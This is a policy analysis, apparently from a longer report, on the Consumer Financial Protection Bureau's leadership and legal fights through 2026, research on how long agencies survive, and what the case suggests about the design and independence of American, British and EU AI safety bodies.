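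His reading makes the deputy clause nearly redundant, since the Vacancies Act would have produced almost the same result without it. But English's reading was awkward too, because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, it might let the head of an independent agency choose a successor and give the president no say until the Senate confirmed someone. Even if her reading had prevailed in 2017, it would have kept her in office only for a limited time, because Republicans held the Senate and could have ended her tenure by confirming a Trump nominee.

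English appealed. In June 2018 Trump nominated Kathy Kraninger as permanent director, and in July English resigned and dropped the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leandra English resigns from CFPB and drops her legal fight* (2018). The appeals court never ruled, so no higher court has settled what the clause means.

### The end of the limit on firing

Trump could appoint Mulvaney only because Cordray had left, about eight months before the end of his term. The for-cause rule kept presidents from firing a director at will until the Supreme Court struck it down on June 29, 2020, in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Seila Law, a California firm that advised people in debt, had refused to hand over documents the Bureau demanded and argued that the Bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The Court agreed by five votes to four, holding that Congress could not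 protect a single director who held so much executive power from being fired at will.

Seven justices then voted to strike out the protection and leave the rest of the law in place. The Bureau's opponents had hoped for a ruling against all of Title X, which would have ended the agency. The Bureau survived, but every new president could now take control of it immediately.

President Biden, a Democrat, was the first to use that power. Kraninger resigned at his request in 2021, with almost three years left in her term. Trump fired Rohit Chopra in 2025, when Chopra had about twenty months left in his term.

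Under the original rule, Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, and Biden could then have appointed a director whose term ran to December 2028. The Bureau's supporters would have had to accept a Trump appointee for most of Biden's presidency, but a Biden appointee would have led the Bureau for most of Trump's second term. The drafters wanted something like this, though it depends on directors serving out their terms, and Cordray left before his ended.

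### What *Slaughter* decided

The 2020 ruling in *Seila Law* left commissioners' job protections in place. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being fired without cause, and in *Seila Law* Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned that Congress could turn the Bureau into a multimember agency. At that point, a commission was the legally safer design.

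In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement in July. On September 22 the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) put that decision on hold while the justices considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

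The final decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on June 29, 2026, exactly six years after *Seila Law*. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the FTC's for-cause protection violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. He reasoned that whoever uses that power must answer to the president, and that the president must be able to fire them.

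Roberts based much of this on accountability, arguing that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Slaughter replied that Congress had relied on the 1935 precedent for decades when designing agencies. Roberts answered that this reliance was the problem, because agencies independent of the president often depend more on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of replacing "90 years of proven, workable practice" with a "half-baked theory", the ABA Journal reported. She expected the ruling to disrupt agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress designed to decide matters using nonpartisan expertise.

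The ruling has limits, but the Court declined to define the outer bounds of executive power. It left open whether Congress may protect Federal Reserve officials, to the extent that the Fed follows the tradition of the early national banks, and it did not decide the position of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that some offices Congress creates have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part.

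On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly in favor of a Federal Reserve official whom Trump had tried to fire for cause, because the administration had not let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Vought's claim that *Slaughter* leaves no independent agencies is nearly right for agencies that write rules and sue companies. Roberts wrote that such agencies are not "independent" in the sense of being free of the president. But the claim is wrong about the government as a whole, because the Court expressly left the Federal Reserve's position undecided. The Bureau can't rely on that exception, even though it belongs to the Federal Reserve System, because *Seila Law* had already settled its director's position.

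*Slaughter* also concerns the removal of officials. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck out an invalid removal provision "while leaving the remainder intact". The duties Congress gave an agency therefore remain law after its leaders lose their protection from removal.

### How Vought stayed for 540 days

The Vacancies Act generally limits an acting head to 210 days. Vought ran the Bureau for 540 days, from February 7, 2025 to August 1, 2026. He could do so because an acting head may stay while a nomination for the permanent post is before the Senate (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, another 210 days begin.

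| Date | Event | Effect on Vought's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | Trump withdraws his first nominee, Jonathan McKernan, who was moving to the Treasury | 210 days begin, ending December 8 |
| November 2025 | Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach | Vought may stay while the nomination is pending |
| January 3, 2026 | The Senate returns Levenbach's nomination without acting on it | Another 210 days begin |
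| August 1, 2026 | The 210 days run out | A third nomination cannot extend his time |

Levenbach worked for Vought at the White House budget office, where he handled energy, water, science and natural resources. He had no background in consumer protection. Observers widely considered the nomination a technical move to give Vought more time. The dates support that view, because Vought would have had to leave in early December without a new nominee.

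Trump had done something similar in 2018. According to Manatt's *Might Courts Force Leadership Change at CFPB?*, Mulvaney's 210 days were due to end on June 22, and Trump announced Kraninger's nomination shortly before then. Mulvaney stayed until December. But Kraninger was a serious candidate who then ran the Bureau for two years.

Congress passed the Vacancies Act partly to protect the Senate's say over appointments, but in Vought's case the Senate had little leverage. Rejecting Levenbach would have given Vought the same 210 days as returning the nomination, so senators who wanted Vought out had to confirm somebody else. The law did set a final date, and Vought gave up the title that day.

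### Paoletta and Johnson

The administration had prepared for Vought's departure. On May 29, 2026, a staff email named Mark Paoletta, the chief legal officer, as deputy director, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought's Exit* (2026). Geoffrey Gradler, who had been deputy since the previous year, became chief of staff. As deputy, Paoletta was the default successor when Vought's time ran out.

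Cordray had tried the same thing with English in 2017, but it failed because the president wanted someone else. In 2026 the president had no other choice in mind, so it worked. The deputy clause could help an outgoing head hand the Bureau to an ally, but only if the president agreed.

The change made little difference to who made policy. Paoletta had led much of the effort to cut staff and was also general counsel at the White House budget office, which Vought still ran. Consumer Finance Monitor cited a Semafor report that Vought would stay on as a senior adviser until a permanent director arrived.

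Trump had nominated Brian Johnson for the permanent post on June 10, as Berry (2026) reported in *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*. Johnson spent more than five years on the staff of the House committee that oversees the Bureau before working at the Bureau itself from December 2017 to March 2020, mostly as deputy or acting deputy director under Mulvaney and Kraninger. He later advised financial firms before joining Capital One.

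At his hearing on July 23, 2026, Brian Johnson distanced himself from plans to eliminate the Bureau. "That is not my intention," he said, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor. "The CFPB is a creature of statute." In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Brian Johnson* (2026), he pledged to "faithfully execute the law as written" and named three priorities: protecting consumers from fraud and scams, keeping the Bureau within its legal limits, and modernizing its operations.

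These answers rule out closing the Bureau without Congress, but they leave room for a very small one. When Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Bureau could keep up its examinations with 77 examiners instead of 350, Johnson said it depended on the examination strategy. She also asked whether he would tell Congress if the White House contacted him about a case against a Trump family company or a big donor, and he disputed the premise. Even a well-intentioned director would find it hard to keep a promise to report such contact, because the president can fire him at will.

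The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 on September 17. Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). By early December, the full Senate had not voted, and the Bureau had gone 22 months without a confirmed director. The court fight over layoffs was partly on hold so that Johnson could review the plan. If the Senate confirms him, his five-year term could run until late 2031, but a new president could dismiss him in January 2029.

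### Three commissions under the same president

If the design explanation is right, a commission should have resisted a hostile president better than a single director did. Trump's second term offers a test, because three agencies with similar work had commissions or boards when it began.

The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans on inauguration day. Trump made one of the Republicans chair that same day, as the law allows. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, followed custom and resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. Trump then fired the two Democrats in March. He would soon have had a majority anyway, since the Senate confirmed Khan's Republican replacement, Mark Meador, in April.

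The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates and insures credit unions, had a board of two Democrats and one Republican. Trump fired both Democrats in April 2025, leaving the Republican chairman, Kyle Hauptman, to run the agency alone. In May, Trump fired the three Democrats on the five-member Consumer Product Safety Commission. One of the two remaining Republicans left in August, leaving a single commissioner in charge. Within eight months of the inauguration, two of the three bodies were in practice run by one person, as the Bureau is.

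Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Some won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court paused the orders reinstating the product safety commissioners and Slaughter. Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, lists the credit union regulator among the agencies that *Slaughter* directly affects.

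Commission members lasted somewhat longer than the Bureau's director. Trump fired Chopra 12 days into his term, the FTC's Democrats after about eight weeks, the credit union board's after about twelve and the product safety commissioners after about fifteen. The differences are probably due more to the order in which the White House got to each agency than to how the agencies were designed.

### Would a commission have stopped Mulvaney?

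The case for a commission looks stronger in 2017. During his first term, Trump did not fire the FTC's Democratic member, and in 2018 he appointed Slaughter to a seat reserved in practice for the other party. He would probably have treated a consumer finance commission the same way.

Trump also couldn't have appointed Mulvaney to a commission as a temporary member. The Vacancies Act excludes members of boards and commissions that govern independent agencies, as Judge Kelly noted in his opinion. Trump would have had to choose a chair from members the Senate had already confirmed, or wait for it to confirm someone new.

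That chair might still have done a lot. At most commissions the chair manages the staff, so a hiring freeze would have been easy. But new rules and lawsuits usually need a majority vote, and so would many of the steps Mulvaney took alone, such as asking a court to delay the payday lending rule. With enough Democrats still in their seats, he would have lost some of those votes.

But under a commission, the change would also have begun sooner. Cordray was a single director whom Trump could not easily fire, so he kept full control for ten months after the inauguration, until November 2017. Under rules like the FTC's, Trump could have installed a Republican chair on the first day. That would have given him partial control early, though he would have waited longer for the full control he gained that November.

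*Slaughter* has removed most of that advantage by letting a president fire the members who would have outvoted the chair. The FTC has usually had three members from the president's party and two from the other, but a limit on how many seats one party may hold doesn't require a president to fill the rest. Firing members can also help a president who wants an agency to do nothing. In January 2025 Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which then had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

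A commission would still have two smaller advantages. The Senate would have confirmed its members for the jobs they were doing, which it had not done for Vought or Paoletta. Members from the other party could also see internal plans and object in public until a president fired them. At the Bureau in February 2025, employees had to do this.

### How far the comparison reaches

The three commissions had members from both parties, but that did not stop a president who was willing to fire commissioners and had a sympathetic Supreme Court. These cases are poor evidence about other presidents. One White House made all the dismissals in one spring, so they are closer to a single test than to three.

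They also give little evidence of how much of an agency's work would have survived. Nobody tried to dismiss nine-tenths of the FTC's staff, but that may be because the FTC faced less hostility than the Bureau, rather than because of its structure. Republicans had wanted to abolish or remake the Bureau since 2011 and had no comparable quarrel with the FTC.

Some firms the Bureau regulates also want a more stable agency. After the ruling, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Now is the time for Congress to reboot the CFPB* called on Congress to build "durable structures" that would work under any administration. Congress can no longer do that by protecting the people who run a regulator. It could still write firmer duties or a minimum budget into the law, which would bind either a single director or a five-member commission.

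## Was the weakness youth or a lack of allies?

In 2017 the Bureau was young and had few organized allies. Studies of how long other agencies last, and what happened to some of them in 2025, help show which mattered more.

### How often agencies close

Many political scientists used to think that federal agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only about 15 percent of the agencies existing in 1923 were gone fifty years later. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

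Lewis used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and educational and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had closed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62.

Lewis measured the risk with a hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies open together and 10 close in the first year, the hazard that year is 10 percent. If 9 of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the hazard is still 10 percent. The agencies on Lewis's list existed for a combined 6,550 years, and dividing the number of closures by that total gives an average hazard of just under 4 percent a year.

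Lewis then used a Cox model, which compares agencies of the same age under different conditions. An agency's risk of closing was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. For example, if the yearly risk were 3 percent under a president from the same party, it would be 5 percent under one from a different party. Over two presidential terms, about 78 of 100 agencies would survive at the lower risk and 66 at the higher. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

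Agencies faced the greatest risk after a complete reversal, in which one party controlled the government when the agency began and the other party controlled it later. Lewis put the increase in risk at 236 percent, which would make it about 3.4 times as high. Multiplying the article's coefficients together, as this kind of model requires, implies a risk nearly five times as high. The Bureau faced such a reversal in 2017 and again in 2025.

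### How the risk changes with age

Two years later, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis used the same list to test an old claim that an agency is in most danger at birth and gets safer every year as it acquires supporters. They dropped temporary agencies and some doubtful cases, which left 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed.

They instead expected the risk of closure to start low, rise while politicians are learning about an agency, and fall once the surviving agencies have proved themselves. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a public failure. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so after one failure politicians may wait to see whether there is another.

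The data mostly fit. One of their models estimated a shape parameter of 0.74, where a value of 1 or more would have meant that the risk falls steadily from birth. But they could not determine when the risk is greatest. Their simplest graph peaks at about five years, a model with a separate estimate for each year of age peaks at two or five, and their conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. The fall after the fifth year is better supported than the rise from the first year to the fifth, which is only borderline significant in the year-by-year model.

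Mulvaney arrived when the Bureau had been open for six years, close to the peak in most of these estimates. But the deeper cuts began when it was thirteen, later than the peak in all of them.

A falling hazard also doesn't prove that age protects agencies. Suppose 50 agencies have strong allies and a 1 percent chance of closing each year, while another 50 have weak allies and a 10 percent chance. The average risk at the start is 5.5 percent. After twenty years, about 41 of the agencies with strong allies remain and only 6 of the others, so the average risk has dropped to about 2.2 percent. It fell because most of the vulnerable agencies closed, even though none of the survivors became safer. Carpenter and Lewis could not rule this out, because measuring each agency's interest-group support would have meant collecting data for more than 6,500 agency-years, a task they left to later researchers.

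Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. A program is smaller than an agency and might be a single grant scheme. They found that closures, restructurings and funding changes were all common. Congress was most likely to kill, cut or transform a program when its partisan makeup differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created the program. This is closer to what happened to the Bureau than a count of closures, but it concerns actions by Congress, and Mulvaney and Vought did most of their work without Congress.

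Laws seem to last longer than agencies. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on state referendums, estimates that half of policies are still in force after about 50 years. The risk of repeal drops substantially after the first few decades. By that standard, the 2010 law is still young, and it has outlasted two attempts to redirect the agency it created.

### Alive on paper

The two agency studies count closures, so they would record the Bureau as a survivor in 2018, when investigations had fallen by three-quarters, and again in 2026. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that politicians can leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget. They excluded such cases because they considered them rare and because deep cuts often come just before a formal closure.

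An agency can also count as dead when part of its work continues under another name. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but moved its remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department.

The Federal Trade Commission shows that an old agency can lose much of its capacity without closing. It was more than 65 years old when President Reagan's appointees took it over in 1981. They brought fewer ambitious cases. The agency's workforce fell by about half over the decade, but Lewis's method would record no event in those years.

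### Older agencies in 2025

The second Trump administration tested this more harshly, because it targeted agencies of very different ages within a few weeks. USAID, the foreign aid agency, was founded in 1961. By March 2025, officials had canceled about 83 percent of its programs, and on July 1 the State Department took over the rest.

Republicans had wanted to abolish the Department of Education since Reagan's first campaign, soon after Congress created it in 1979. In 2002 The Wilson Quarterly cited it as an example of an agency that had survived countless vows to abolish it. In March 2025, its leaders cut the workforce from about 4,100 to about 2,200, and Trump ordered the education secretary to prepare to close it. A judge blocked the layoffs in May, but the Supreme Court let them go ahead in July.

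| Body | Years open in January 2025 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | 63 | Most programs canceled; State Department absorbed the rest |
| Department of Education | 44 | Lost almost half its staff |
| The Bureau | 13 | Most work halted; courts blocked mass layoffs |
| Development Finance Corporation | 5 | Congress more than tripled its investment limit |

Age did not visibly protect these agencies. The Bureau kept more of its staff than the older USAID did, mainly because a judge stopped the layoffs in time. Age may have helped the Education Department under earlier presidents, who didn't close it in four decades, but they also usually lacked the votes in Congress and didn't try to close it without them. At most, the Bureau's short history made Mulvaney's job somewhat easier in 2017, and it doesn't explain what happened in 2025.

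### A young agency that grew

The International Development Finance Corporation, the last body in the table, invests in private projects in poorer countries. It worked in the same field as USAID and was less than a tenth as old. Officials treated it as a useful tool while they were dismantling USAID. In December 2025 Congress extended the corporation's authority to 2031 and raised the limit on its commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion.

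The Development Finance Corporation had allies that USAID lacked. American companies could make money from its projects, and members of both parties saw it as an answer to Chinese lending abroad. Congress created it in 2018 as part of a larger bill that passed the Senate 93 to 6, whereas the law that created the Bureau won only three Republican votes in each chamber. But Trump had signed the 2018 law, so Lewis would have predicted that he would spare the corporation regardless of its allies.

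The Space Force, the newest branch of the US military, avoids that difficulty. Trump championed it and signed the law creating it in December 2019. Many Democrats had mocked the idea, but President Biden kept the Space Force when he took office thirteen months later. Its budget grew from about $15 billion to about $29 billion in three years, partly because it absorbed work from the other services. Its allies included defense contractors and members of Congress with bases in their states. Neither body regulates an industry, so neither faced the kind of opposition the Bureau did. Still, both cases fit the explanation that an agency's strength depends on its support, and count against the view that a new agency is weak simply because it is new.

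### Popular, but not with the people in charge

The Bureau also had allies, but they did much more to help it survive than to help it do its work. Sweet (2026) reports in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* that, as of June 2026, the Bureau had "largely been inoperable" since Trump's return, and that much of its recent activity had gone into undoing its earlier work.

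Most of the Bureau's supporters were ordinary voters. During Mulvaney's year, about three-fourths of likely voters supported the Bureau's existence, according to The Hill's *Poll*. Fortune (2025) reported an Economist/YouGov poll from the week of the stop-work orders in which 50 percent viewed the Bureau favorably and 19 percent unfavorably. Respondents also viewed USAID positively, but it still closed.

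Republican opinion is harder to read because it depends heavily on how pollsters ask. For *Policy Support* (2025), YouGov asked 1,117 adults about eliminating the Bureau without first describing it. More Republicans supported elimination than opposed it, and a third were unsure. Polls paid for by the Bureau's supporters found more Republican support for it. Americans for Financial Reform's *Survey on Financial Regulation* (2025) found that 60 percent of Republicans favored the Bureau. In *New Polling Shows Broad, Bipartisan Support for Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Lake, Mermin and colleagues (2026) put Republican support at 77 percent among likely voters, after respondents heard a description of the Bureau's mission to prevent "deceptive, unfair, and abusive" practices.

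| Poll and answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February 2025: support eliminating the Bureau | 21% | 8% | 14% | 40% |
| YouGov, February 2025: oppose eliminating it | 48% | 72% | 48% | 26% |
| Americans for Financial Reform, March 2025: favor the Bureau | 67% | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| Lake and colleagues, May 2026: favor it after a description | 80% | 86% | 69% | 77% |
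| Lake and colleagues, May 2026: favor Trump eliminating it | 15% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Lake and colleagues, May 2026: oppose Trump eliminating it | 67% | 91% | 47% | 45% |

How strongly people felt may matter more than these totals. In the 2026 poll, 82 percent of Democrats strongly opposed Trump eliminating the Bureau, but only 21 percent of Republicans did. Republican voters mostly liked the Bureau's work, but few cared enough to oppose a Republican official who stopped that work.

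This support did not protect a rule the Bureau issued in late 2024, which capped most overdraft fees at large banks at $5. Congress canceled the rule in the spring of 2025, by 52 to 48 in the Senate and 217 to 211 in the House, and only one Republican senator voted to keep it. Lake and colleagues found that 77 percent of Republicans and 92 percent of Democrats wanted the cap back.

### Why the abolition bills failed

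Congress could cancel that rule with a simple majority, but abolishing the Bureau would have taken 60 votes in the Senate, which its opponents never had.

The House passed several bills to remake the Bureau. In July 2011 it voted 241 to 173 to replace the director with a five-member commission. The Democratic Senate never took up the bill, and Obama would have vetoed it. In June 2017 the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act by 233 to 186. It would have kept a single director but let the president fire that person at will. It would also have put the Bureau under yearly appropriations and ended its power to examine firms. Republicans held the presidency and both houses, but had only 52 senators, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

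Senate Republicans chose to bargain instead. The banking bill they passed in March 2018 loosened rules for smaller banks and won 67 votes, 17 of them from the Democratic caucus. It did not change the Bureau's structure or funding, because its managers needed the votes of Democrats who were willing to help their local banks but not to dismantle the Bureau. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas repeatedly introduced a bill to abolish the Bureau, but it never came close to passing.

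By spring 2018, Republicans also had less reason to press for a new law, since Mulvaney was already giving them much of what they wanted. The support and design explanations both apply here, because the Bureau's Senate allies could block a bill with 41 votes, but the Bureau's design gave them no vote on how many investigations Mulvaney opened.

### Firms that wanted rules kept

Some firms that the Bureau regulates also relied on parts of its work. When the payday lenders' challenge to its funding reached the Supreme Court, the trade groups for mortgage lenders, home builders and real estate agents filed a brief that took no side on the constitutional question but warned that wiping out the Bureau's past rules would throw the mortgage market into confusion. Lenders had built their systems around those rules, which included a safe harbor that protected them from lawsuits.

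Financial technology companies had more to gain. A 2024 rule required banks to give a customer's data, free of charge, to any budgeting or payment app the customer chose. Bank trade groups sued at once, and in May 2025 Vought's lawyers sided with the banks and asked the judge to strike the rule down. That July, JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, planned to charge for the data, and technology and cryptocurrency firms complained to the White House. By the end of the month, the Bureau had told the court it would rewrite the rule instead.

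These companies got a hearing that the defenders of the overdraft cap did not. They were few, rich and organized, and had good access to the administration, so the support explanation would predict this. But they were defending a rule that made them money, and had no stake in whether examiners visited debt collectors.

Larger business groups seem to want a Bureau under friendly leadership. In its December 2026 letter to senators, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised Brian Johnson's "pursuit of free-market policies". The Chamber presumably expects the agency to last for a while, since it is trying to get a director confirmed.

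### Service members and consumer groups

Military families should have been the customers best able to protect the Bureau's work, because politicians of both parties like to be seen helping them. In October 2018, attorneys general from 33 states and territories, including Republicans, urged Mulvaney to resume examining lenders for violations of the Military Lending Act, but he did not.

In April 2025, a memo from Vought's team named service members and veterans among its few priorities for enforcement. Their political standing got them into the memo, but less than three months later it did not stop the Bureau from canceling an order that required Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund about $80 million in overdraft fees.

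Consumer groups had less influence with the administration. Consumer Federation of America's *Defend the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) asked members of Congress to oppose a bill on the complaint database and to "use floor time" to speak up for the Bureau. These requests give an idea of what the groups thought they could get from Congress. They achieved more in court, where a judge has to consider a good argument even from a plaintiff with no votes to offer. There, they joined the employees' union in the lawsuit that stopped the layoffs.

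### What the states took over

State attorneys general could do some of the Bureau's work because the 2010 law lets them enforce many of its protections. After the Bureau dropped its case against Capital One in February 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the bank in May over the same savings accounts. In August she sued the company behind the payment network Zelle, which the Bureau had also stopped pursuing. New York widened its consumer law in December 2025 to cover unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones.

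This protected some consumers, depending on where they lived. A state with a large legal staff and a Democratic attorney general could take on a national bank. Many other states lacked the money or the will to do so, and a judgment won by New York would not necessarily help a customer in Texas.

The law also limits what states can do about the largest banks. A state can sue a national bank for breaking one of the Bureau's rules, but generally not for breaking the 2010 law's broad ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. When the Bureau or Congress cancels a rule, states can no longer enforce it against national banks. State examiners also cannot go into a national bank and inspect its files, as the Bureau's could, so a state attorney general will probably not find out that a bank is crediting payments late if its customers haven't noticed.

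## What the case teaches about AI safety bodies

Governments began setting up AI safety bodies in 2023, twelve years after the Bureau opened. The three main ones are the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. The first two have less legal protection than the Bureau ever had. The European office's work is based on a law, but that law gives the powers to the office's parent, the European Commission.

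### The American center

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 without a law from Congress, placing it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

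The 2025 change to the AI Safety Institute was a mild redirection. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that an early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the name and left the responsibilities largely unchanged. The final name dropped the word. The Commerce Department also told the center to look for backdoors in foreign systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but the center continued testing advanced models. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treated the center as having the same core mission under a new name.

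Under its current mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main government contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps companies write voluntary standards, and runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as models helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It can't make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine.

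The center's leadership has been even less stable than the Bureau's. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In early November the center still had no permanent head. It had also lost staff, and the Associated Press story describes it as "tiny".

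Two former officials told the Associated Press the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions, so it isn't clear how much the arrangement has changed.

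The center still publishes methods, so the same story's claim that it no longer publishes its research is too strong. Its findings about specific models have become harder to get, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Since then, however, NIST has issued guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. It is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps someone do a task they could not otherwise do.

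### The September accord and the bills in Congress

The White House has given much of its newest work on AI risk to others. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

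The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of these commitments gives the center a role. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

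The companies agreed on the dates with a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the task force has 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that at its first official meeting, on October 15, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

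All of this overlaps with the center's work. The 2010 law gave the Bureau its power to examine banks, so a president could leave that power unused but couldn't hand it to a White House task force. By contrast, a president can sideline the center without closing it or even changing its instructions.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. The bill appears not to have become law by November, since the center was then using a different name from the one in the bill.

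Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. In both cases he said nobody yet knew the right number.

Other bills apply to the companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced systems. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department. Either approach would change the center's position, because developers can currently decline to take part.

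### The British institute and the European office

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the American center, it tests models that companies share voluntarily. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

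The British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director that year, Adam Beaumont, came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make the institute more independent of ministers, but the government had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

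The EU AI Office resembles the Bureau more closely, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, backs its work with penalties. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. From August 2, 2026, it can also fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office's first director was Lucilla Sioli, a career Commission official. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and its money comes from the Commission's wider budget.

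The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the office but keeps the right to organize its own departments. Mulvaney used a similar freedom when he took cases away from the Bureau's fair lending office. A Commission that wanted less enforcement could also assign fewer people to the office or open fewer cases.

| | The Bureau | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
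|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title X of the 2010 law | None of its own; a House committee approved one in June 2026 | None as of late 2025, though ministers had promised one | The AI Act, which gives the powers to the Commission |
| Duties with deadlines | Reports to Congress, including one on complaints by March 31 each year | None in a law of its own | None in a law of its own | Several for the Commission, including a review of the office by August 2028 |
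| Funding | Federal Reserve, up to $466.8 million in fiscal 2026 | Yearly appropriations, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Its department's budget, about eight times CAISI's | The Commission's budget |
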